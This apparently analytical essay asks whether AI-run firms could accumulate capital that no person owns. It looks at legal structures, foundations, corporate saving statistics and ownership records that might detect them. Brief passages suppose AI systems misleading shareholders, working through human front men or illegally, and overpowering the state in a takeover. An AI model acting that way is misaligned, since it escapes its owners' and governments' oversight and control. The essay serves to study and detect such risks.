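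A ring of companies that own each other could also have no human owners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can control a legal entity through private agreements. In one version, a person sets up two limited liability companies (LLCs), makes each the owner of the other, writes an agreement that puts software in charge, and withdraws. Many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no owner for about 90 days, and the circular ownership is meant to avoid this. Courts would probably not accept the arrangement, especially once somebody claimed the assets.

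Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise "decentralised autonomous organisations", which software can run according to preset rules. These normally have human members, but Arbel and colleagues think the legal step from them to A-corps is modest.

### Capital that already has no ordinary owner

Universities, foundations and trusts have held capital without ordinary shareholders for centuries. The figures in the table are approximate.

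| Holder | Assets | Payout | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American university endowments | $870 billion (2024) | About 5% of assets a year, by choice | State attorneys general |
| American private foundations | Over $1 trillion | At least about 5% of assets a year, by law | Tax authority |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Denmark | €142 billion (2024) | About 1% of assets in grants | Danish Business Authority |
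| Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer, owned by a Dutch foundation | – | 15% of profit to the foundation | Foundation's board; prosecutors can go to court |
| Trusts in South Dakota | $360 billion (2020) | Whatever the trust's founder specified | Beneficiaries |

Novo Nordisk and Ingka are owned by industrial foundations, which control a business and usually spend their income on charity. Ingka reinvests 85 per cent of its profit. No shareholder can demand a larger payout, so an AI-run firm with a similar structure could legally retain nearly all of its profit.

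Enforcement is also weak. A student cannot sue a university for a larger scholarship just because its endowment has grown, and a state attorney general has many other duties. Some American states even presume that spending more than 7 per cent of a university's endowment in a year is imprudent.

Yet these bodies do benefit people, largely because their trustees want to spend money on research, scholarships or medicine. If AI systems replaced the trustees, the legal minimum for spending would matter much more. Under the same assumption about patience, Korinek and Lockwood recommend that a nonprofit AI system working for humanity spend 4 per cent of its resources on people each year, which is close to the 5 per cent rule for American private foundations.

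Governments have sometimes restricted capital that accumulates without being paid out. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until all his living sons and grandsons had died. Parliament responded in 1800 by limiting such accumulation, in most cases to 21 years. Thellusson's own trust survived, but lawsuits and costs used up most of the growth before his heirs divided the money in the 1850s. In 2009 Parliament dropped the limit for new private trusts but kept it for charities.

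### AI systems that hold property themselves

If an AI system could own property, its firm would need no human owner. Existing law does not generally treat AI systems as persons who can own property, and some American states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota and Utah followed, and several other states were considering bills by June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator had announced another bill in September.

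Laws that only deny AI personhood would not prevent an AI from running a company, because the company is already a legal person and can own the assets. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from owning property and from holding leadership positions in businesses, which would probably rule out A-corps there.

Controlling money does not always require legally owning it. Anyone with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and software can store a key. A court could rule that the money belongs to someone else but might be unable to recover it.

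### Would somebody not get very rich?

If AI makes firms very profitable, their owners should become very rich. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. AI systems might earn wages too, but companies could make so many copies that those wages would barely cover the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the AIs' income at more than 50 per cent. The critique therefore expects extreme inequality among people, which it considers about ten times as likely as a future in which AI follows human intentions but everybody still loses power.

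A politician could also win votes by promising to spend the firms' profits on the public, and a dictator could spend them on himself. For the capital to benefit no person, owners, voters and rulers would all have to leave the money alone.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that owners may already have enough. An owner with $100 billion who earns 5 per cent on it and spends $100 million a year reinvests 98 per cent of her income. But she could sell her shares or give them away, and the government could tax her, so the wealth is still usable.

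Competition rewards owners who let AI make the decisions, but it does not require them to give up ownership. One argument is that firms that pay out profits lose to firms that reinvest them. Suppose two firms earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests 6 points and pays out 4, while the other reinvests everything. After 30 years the second is three times as large, which may help it drive the first out of business. But shareholders still own the larger firm, and the first could have kept up by selling new shares, as Alphabet did in 2026 while still paying dividends.

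Competition between owners is more troubling. Those who consume least end up with most of the capital, so if AI systems could own property, they might gradually come to own more than people who spend part of their income. Growiec and colleagues model this mechanism, which makes whether AI can own property more important than how fast any one firm grows.

Owners might also delegate their votes to AI. Many already let fund managers vote for them, and JPMorgan's asset management business said in January 2026 that it would use an in-house AI tool to help with votes at American companies. If shareholders' AI systems always voted with the AI running the companies, no human would be deciding dividends. Shareholders could take their votes back, but only if they noticed a problem, which would be hard if the AI misled them.

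The critique also describes how this could happen without large-scale deception. People come to believe that AI systems deserve resources for their own goals, and they prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Those who object own a shrinking share of the economy. The story is coherent, but most owners would have to neglect their own interests for decades, and a few who kept pursuing theirs could become very rich.

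Weak enforcement is a more practical problem, at least for small firms. Growiec and colleagues note that an AI could work through human front men or operate illegally. Many US states do not require LLCs to disclose their owners, and since March 2025 the federal government has exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their owners to the Treasury. Large AI-run firms would be harder to hide because they need data centres, electricity and land, which a government can find and seize.

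Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has less reason to look after its citizens. That could explain why most people would get little, but officials would still have the money. If AI systems became strong enough to ignore the state, property law would no longer protect anybody. Growiec and colleagues treat that as an AI takeover, separate from the gradual growth of AI-owned capital.

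Capital that benefits no person seems possible on a small scale through hidden ownership or neglected legal structures. On a large scale, it probably requires AI systems that deceive or overpower people. Without such systems, it is more likely that a few owners or officials would become very rich.

### What exists today

The legal structures for this exist, but there is no well-documented case of a large firm that AI controls and whose capital no person can draw on. Foundations and trusts have human managers, and the A-corp is still a proposal.

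The closest examples are small. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, and the chatbot later became associated with cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. Ayrey controlled the wallets. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, setting prices and ordering stock. Anthropic owned the shop throughout, and it lost money, though models have improved a great deal since then.

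## Could corporate saving data reveal AI-run firms accumulating capital?

A large firm with no human claimant would keep whatever it did not pay in wages and taxes, so it would raise the corporate saving rate. Ordinary firms also raise that rate, for ordinary reasons. Suppose the 100-unit company sector contains some AI-run firms that never pay a dividend, and compare them with firms that use just as little labour but have human owners:

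| Per 100 of value added | Ordinary firms | Automated, human-owned | AI-run, never distributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 57 | 5 | 5 |
| Taxes | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Dividends | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Saving | 25 | 50 | 80 |

If the AI-run firms produce a share *a* of the sector's value added and ordinary firms produce the rest, then:

saving rate = 25 × (1 − a) + 80 × a = 25 + 55a

If AI-run firms produce 10 per cent of corporate value added, the corporate saving rate is 30.5 per cent. To match the 9-point rise that Chen and colleagues measured after 1980, AI-run firms would need a share of 9/55, or about 16 per cent.

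Automated firms with human owners also raise the saving rate, by 25a, so they cause the same 9-point rise when they produce 36 per cent of value added. An analyst who saw the rate climb from 25 to 34 per cent could not tell which kind of firm had caused it. The two kinds differ by the 30 paid in dividends, so at any given share the two economies' saving rates differ by 30a, which reaches 9 points only when the firms produce 30 per cent of value added. Nobody could observe this gap directly, because only one of the two economies would exist.

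### How late would the signal come?

Smaller rises are hard to distinguish from errors in the accounts. The American gross saving rate for 2025 could be from 19 to 21 per cent, depending on which account is right. AI-run firms producing 3.6 per cent of value added could raise the rate by 2 points, and statisticians could reasonably attribute the change to measurement error.

How long the warning takes to appear depends on how fast AI-run firms grow. If a firm retains earnings of 80 a year and owns equipment worth 200, a fifth of which wears out each year, it spends 40 on replacement and the other 40 makes it 20 per cent larger. If it needed equipment worth 300 to produce the same output, replacement would take 60 and the firm would grow by less than 7 per cent. In the table, AI-run firms start at 1 per cent of value added and all other firms grow by 3 per cent a year.

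| Yearly growth of AI-run firms | Years until saving rate is up 2 points | Years until it is up 9 points | Years until AI-run firms produce half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| 20% | 9 | 19 | 30 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 12 |

At 10 per cent growth, the saving rate would rise more slowly than it did after 1980, and most people would probably see it as a continuation of that trend. At 50 per cent, the increase would be fast enough to look suspicious, but governments would have about four years after the 9-point rise before AI-run firms produced half of corporate output.

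### What else raises the saving rate?

Ordinary automation is the most likely cause of a false alarm because it lowers wages no matter who owns the firm. American employees' pay fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share in nearly a century, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Accounts for nonfinancial corporations show who received the share that workers lost. These accounts are in the Federal Reserve's annual table and, for the latest quarter, in its *IMA Tables* (2026), which set out income, saving and wealth by sector.

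| Share of value added, % | 2019 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits | 58.7 | 56.6 | 55.9 |
| Taxes | 10.4 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Interest, dividends and similar payments, net | 9.2 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Other transfers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gross saving | 20.8 | 19.9 | 19.8 |

Workers' share fell by 2.9 points. In the 100-unit example, that happens when automated firms take over 5.6 per cent of value added from ordinary ones. If those firms never distributed anything, saving would have risen by about 3 points. If people owned them, saving would have risen by 1.4 points and dividends by 1.1. Saving actually fell by 1 point, while payments to lenders and shareholders rose by 2 and taxes by 2, partly because of tariffs. So far, the money has been leaving the companies. The comparison is crude, since wages can fall for reasons unrelated to automation, but it is evidence against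 AI-run firms already hoarding profits on a large scale.

A rise in corporate saving caused by buybacks can also be mistaken for AI-run firms accumulating capital. If the 100-unit sector replaced its dividends with buybacks, its saving rate would rise as much as if AI-run firms had taken over 18 per cent of value added.

AI capital spending is harder to dismiss because it can raise saving and investment together, as a self-expanding AI-run firm would. The data centre boom that Epoch AI charted raises saving first through chipmakers' profits and then through depreciation. Net saving excludes depreciation, and for American nonfinancial corporations it had fallen to 4.2 per cent of value added by early 2026. The AI build-out also relies increasingly on lenders and new shareholders, whereas a firm that kept 80 out of every 100 would need neither.

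Companies may also keep profits out of caution, as in Japan. An AI-run firm focused on growth would invest the money, but one that preferred a large financial reserve would look much like a cautious Japanese company in the saving data.

A government refund can raise measured corporate saving enough to look like AI-run firms accumulating capital. In the first quarter of 2026, one widely used measure of gross saving by American nonfinancial corporations jumped from 21.0 to 24.5 per cent of value added, according to the Federal Reserve. By the formula above, firms that never distribute profits could have caused this rise only by gaining 6 per cent of corporate output in three months. The cause was almost certainly tariff refunds. The measure includes one-off transfers, and companies received about $140 billion of these that quarter (an annual rate of $559 billion). Without them, the saving rate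 hardly changed. The Federal Reserve tables for the same quarter also list a new asset called "tariff refund receivable".

The same measure has also given a false signal in the other direction. In FRED data, it fell by 41 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, when Congress imposed the one-off tax on past foreign profits, and recovered fully in the next quarter. Saving measured before transfers such as this tax would be a better way to watch for AI-run firms.

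### What would the saving rate miss?

An AI-run firm can control a lot of computing power without saving much. Suppose it rents its data centre for 70 a year instead of owning one. The rent counts as a purchased service, so the firm's value added falls from 100 to 30. If it pays 5 in wages and 5 in taxes, it saves 20 instead of 80. The 70 in rent appears in the accounts of the data centre's owner, whose shareholders may well be people, so renting can let some of the money reach them.

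The accounts have a bigger gap in how they treat what an AI might do with its income, because national accountants assume that companies do not consume. If an AI-run firm spent its 80 on computing for goals of its own, unrelated to its business, statisticians would normally record the spending as a cost of production. Its value added would be 20, of which 5 went to workers and 15 to the government, and its saving would be zero. The firm would look small and heavily taxed. If it used the computing to build software or data for later use, the spending should count as investment and so as saving, but statisticians would have to find out what the computing was for.

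Dividends between AI-run firms cause a different problem. If one firm pays its whole 80 to another, the saving appears in the recipient's accounts instead of the payer's. Total corporate saving is still right, but many American series cover only nonfinancial corporations, and statisticians may class the recipient as financial if it is a holding company. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, net saving by American financial businesses nearly doubled, from an annual rate of $320 billion to $614 billion, while nonfinancial corporations stayed at $677 billion. Nothing connects that rise with AI-run firms, but the nonfinancial series alone would not have shown it.

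Foreign ownership can hide about half of the saving. If a foundation in a tax haven owns an American AI-run firm, American statisticians treat the firm's retained profit, after depreciation, as if it had gone abroad. If 40 of the 80 that the firm saves from every 100 of value added is depreciation, only that 40 counts as American corporate saving. The corporate saving rate is then 25 + 15a per cent, where a is the share of corporate value added that such firms produce, so they would have to produce 60 per cent of it to raise the rate by 9 points. The world total would still include the other 40 if the haven reports it.

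The data reveal even less about saving by unincorporated firms. Federal Reserve tables put their net saving at exactly zero in each of the seven quarters from mid-2024 to early 2026, because the accounts treat the owners as taking out all the profit. These firms produced value added at an annual rate of $5.4 trillion in early 2026, a third as much as nonfinancial corporations. Many limited liability companies (LLCs) fall into this group because American tax law lets them file as partnerships. Two LLCs that owned each other and were run by software could therefore keep all their profit while the national accounts credited households with the income.

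A large group's total payout can also conceal accumulation in one division. If a group earns 100, including 40 from an AI-run division that reinvests everything, and pays 30 in dividends from its other businesses, its payout ratio is an unremarkable 30 per cent. Shareholders may not mind, since they also own the division, but their control over it could weaken for years before the group's total payout changed.

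### Which pattern would be more telling?

Firms that accumulated capital for nobody would invest what they saved, so saving and investment would rise together. Their net payout to shareholders would fall. Investors would pay little for shares that never yield anything, so the firms' market value would lag behind their assets. The table compares this pattern with what companies have done.

| | Saving rate | Investment rate | Net payout | Market value relative to assets |
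|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that never distribute | Up | Up | Down | Down |
| World after 1980 | Up | Flat | Flat or up | Up |
| Japan from the late 1990s | High | Weak | Low, then up | Low, then up |
| United States, 2023 to early 2026 | Flat | Flat | Down | Up |

Corporate saving rose after 1980, as it would if AI-run firms were accumulating capital, but the other signs of such accumulation did not match. Japan came closer, because its companies' shares were cheap relative to their assets and payouts were low, but the investment expected of firms accumulating capital was missing.

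One of the warning signs is present in recent American figures. The table takes saving and investment from the Federal Reserve's sector accounts, and net payout is calculated from the Federal Reserve's table of dividends and share issues. The last row is the Federal Reserve's published ratio of the market value of equity to net assets.

| American nonfinancial corporations | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
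|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving, % of value added | 20.4 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Investment, % of value added | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Net payout, % of value added | 14.1 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Market value, % of net assets | 201 | 232 | 237 | 225 |

Net payout fell by more than a third in just over two years, but it had also been below 9 per cent in 2020, so the level is not unusual. Dividends hardly changed, at 9.8 per cent of value added in 2023 and 9.6 per cent in early 2026. Net payout fell because companies shifted from buying back shares to selling new ones, and people who buy new shares get a claim on the company in return. Falling payouts at companies that were not raising outside money would be a better warning sign.

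The Federal Reserve tables stop in March 2026. BEA reports that profits rose strongly in the next two quarters, and saving may have risen with them. Saving could later fall, since Estrada (2026), in *Record corporate profits*, reports a warning that profits at 13.4 per cent of GDP may be hard to sustain. A general fall in profits would lower the saving rate and could hide growth in AI-run firms for several years.

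Of the four signs, market value is the most informative for a single company but one of the least useful for a whole country. If firms with 5 per cent of American corporate net assets had shares worth nothing, and all others kept their average valuation, the ratio of market value to net assets would drop from 237 to 225 per cent. A nearly identical drop occurred in the first quarter of 2026, when share prices fell for ordinary reasons.

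A less familiar statistic, corporate net worth, comes closer to measuring capital without an owner. International accounting rules define it as a company's assets minus its debts and the market value of its shares. If a company has assets of 100, debts of 30 and shares worth 50, the remaining 20 is wealth that appears only on the company's own balance sheet. If the company had no shareholders, its net worth would be 70.

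On this definition, American nonfinancial corporations had a net worth of minus $50.9 trillion at the end of 2025, because investors valued them at far more than their recorded assets. Trillions of dollars of ownerless capital could go unnoticed in that total. The statistic would reveal this capital only if someone calculated it for each company and added up the positive values, so that the high valuations of companies like Nvidia and Microsoft did not cancel them out. Many ordinary companies with poor prospects would also have positive net worth, so a positive value alone would not show that a company was accumulating ownerless capital.

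### Following profits to people

A better test would trace a firm's profits to see whether they reach a person. Two papers describe what such a test should measure. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* defines a share of capital whose income goes to AI systems, but its framework is not meant to produce numbers and it does not estimate that share. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the economy could look prosperous by the usual measures while people lost influence over it, and calls for research to estimate how far this has gone. It suggests tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Neither paper offers a way to trace a firm's profits to their final owners, and no statistical office publishes this information.

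Two ratios would do most of the work. Both count money or shares as reaching people if they go to households, pension funds, governments or charities:

receipts ratio = (dividends and buybacks people receive) / after-tax profit

claims ratio = market value of the shares people own / (assets − debts)

Berkshire Hathaway under Buffett would have had a low receipts ratio in many years but a high claims ratio, since its shareholders could sell at any time. A Chinese state oil company before 2007 would have had a receipts ratio near zero and no market price for its unlisted parent, so the test would flag it. That seems right, because citizens were getting very little from those profits. An AI-run firm owned by a rich founder would pass if she could sell it, however little money she took out. A firm without human owners would score zero on both ratios.

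Ownership records cannot replace the receipts ratio. In the ring of three companies, households own 10 per cent of each company and another member of the ring owns the rest. Tracing the owners of the owners gives households 10 per cent, plus 10 per cent of the remaining 90, and so on, which adds up to 100 per cent on paper (10 + 9 + 8.1 + …). Yet the receipts ratio is only 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the ring.

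The figures could come from four kinds of record. The thresholds are judgements, chosen to admit fast-growing companies and exclude most others.

| Record | Who holds it | Delay | Main gap | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Securities regulators; in Britain, Companies House for private firms too | 2–3 months for large listed American firms; up to 9 months for private British ones | Most private American firms publish nothing | Keeps over 90% of after-tax profit for five years, net of buybacks, without selling shares |
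| Registers of ultimate owners | Companies House; national registers in the EU; the US Treasury | Weeks after a change | Owners below about 25%; American-formed companies are exempt | People hold under half the rights to profit, and none of them can force a payout |
| Dividends households receive | Tax authorities; BEA for national totals | About two years for tax statistics; one month for BEA | Retirement accounts are missing from personal tax returns | Receipts ratio below 10% over five years |
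| Business tax returns | Tax authorities | One to two years; confidential | Offshore owners and chains of partnerships | No individual found behind the firm or any of its owners |

Structured company filings are the easiest data to start with. Epoch AI used machine-readable tags in the filings of five companies to compare their cash flow and capital spending, and had to adjust only for Amazon, which uses a different tag for capital spending. Anyone could run the same calculation for every listed American company each quarter, but it would miss private firms, which are the most likely to have no human owner.

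Owner registers are meant to show who owns a firm, but they allow some answers that don't reveal whether it has an owner. A British company may declare that nobody meets the 25 per cent threshold, which could be true of a firm with many small shareholders or one with no shareholders. European rules let a company name a senior manager when it cannot identify an owner, so a firm without owners could still have a person's name in the register. Registrars could fix this cheaply by recording "widely held" and "no owner exists" as separate answers.

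BEA's monthly figure for household dividends is a weak check on whether payouts reach households, because BEA derives it largely from what companies report paying. It would count a dividend to an unrecognised AI-run firm as household income. Individual tax records are a better check because they are independent of the companies' own figures. Sweden's old wealth tax records show how good such data can be.

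American tax records show more about private firms, because a partnership has to report each partner's share of its income. Cooper, McClelland and colleagues used 2011 returns for *Business in the United States* (2016) and could not classify the partners who received 20 per cent of partnership income. Another 15 per cent arose in partnerships that owned one another in circles. There is no reason to think AI was involved, since lawyers and tax planners can create such structures without it. The income with unclear ownership is therefore far larger than any early trace of AI-run firms would be, and circular ownership is very weak evidence that AI runs a firm.

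For the whole economy, it would be reasonable to raise an alarm when flagged firms produce 1 per cent of corporate value added, which was about $156 billion for American nonfinancial corporations in 2025. By the time their share reached 16 per cent, the saving rate would have risen by 9 points.

Most flagged firms would still be false positives. Suppose a country has 10,000 large companies, five of which accumulate capital for nobody. If the test catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in every 200 of the others, investigators get a list of 54 companies, four of them real cases. They could check 54 companies by hand, so the error rate is tolerable as long as nobody treats being on the list as proof. They would also have to find out who makes each company's decisions, because these records don't show whether people or AI systems run it.

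Delay is the more serious weakness. The evidence takes seven years to complete, because it requires five years of accounts and another two years of waiting for tax data. If AI-run firms start at 1 per cent of value added and grow by 10 per cent a year, they reach only 1.6 per cent by then. If they grow by 50 per cent a year, they reach 12 per cent, and the evidence is complete only about a year before the crude saving rate would show its 9-point rise. If growth is fast, a government would do better to skip the statistics and require every company above a certain size to name a person who could order it to pay out its profits, then check that the person exists and has that power.
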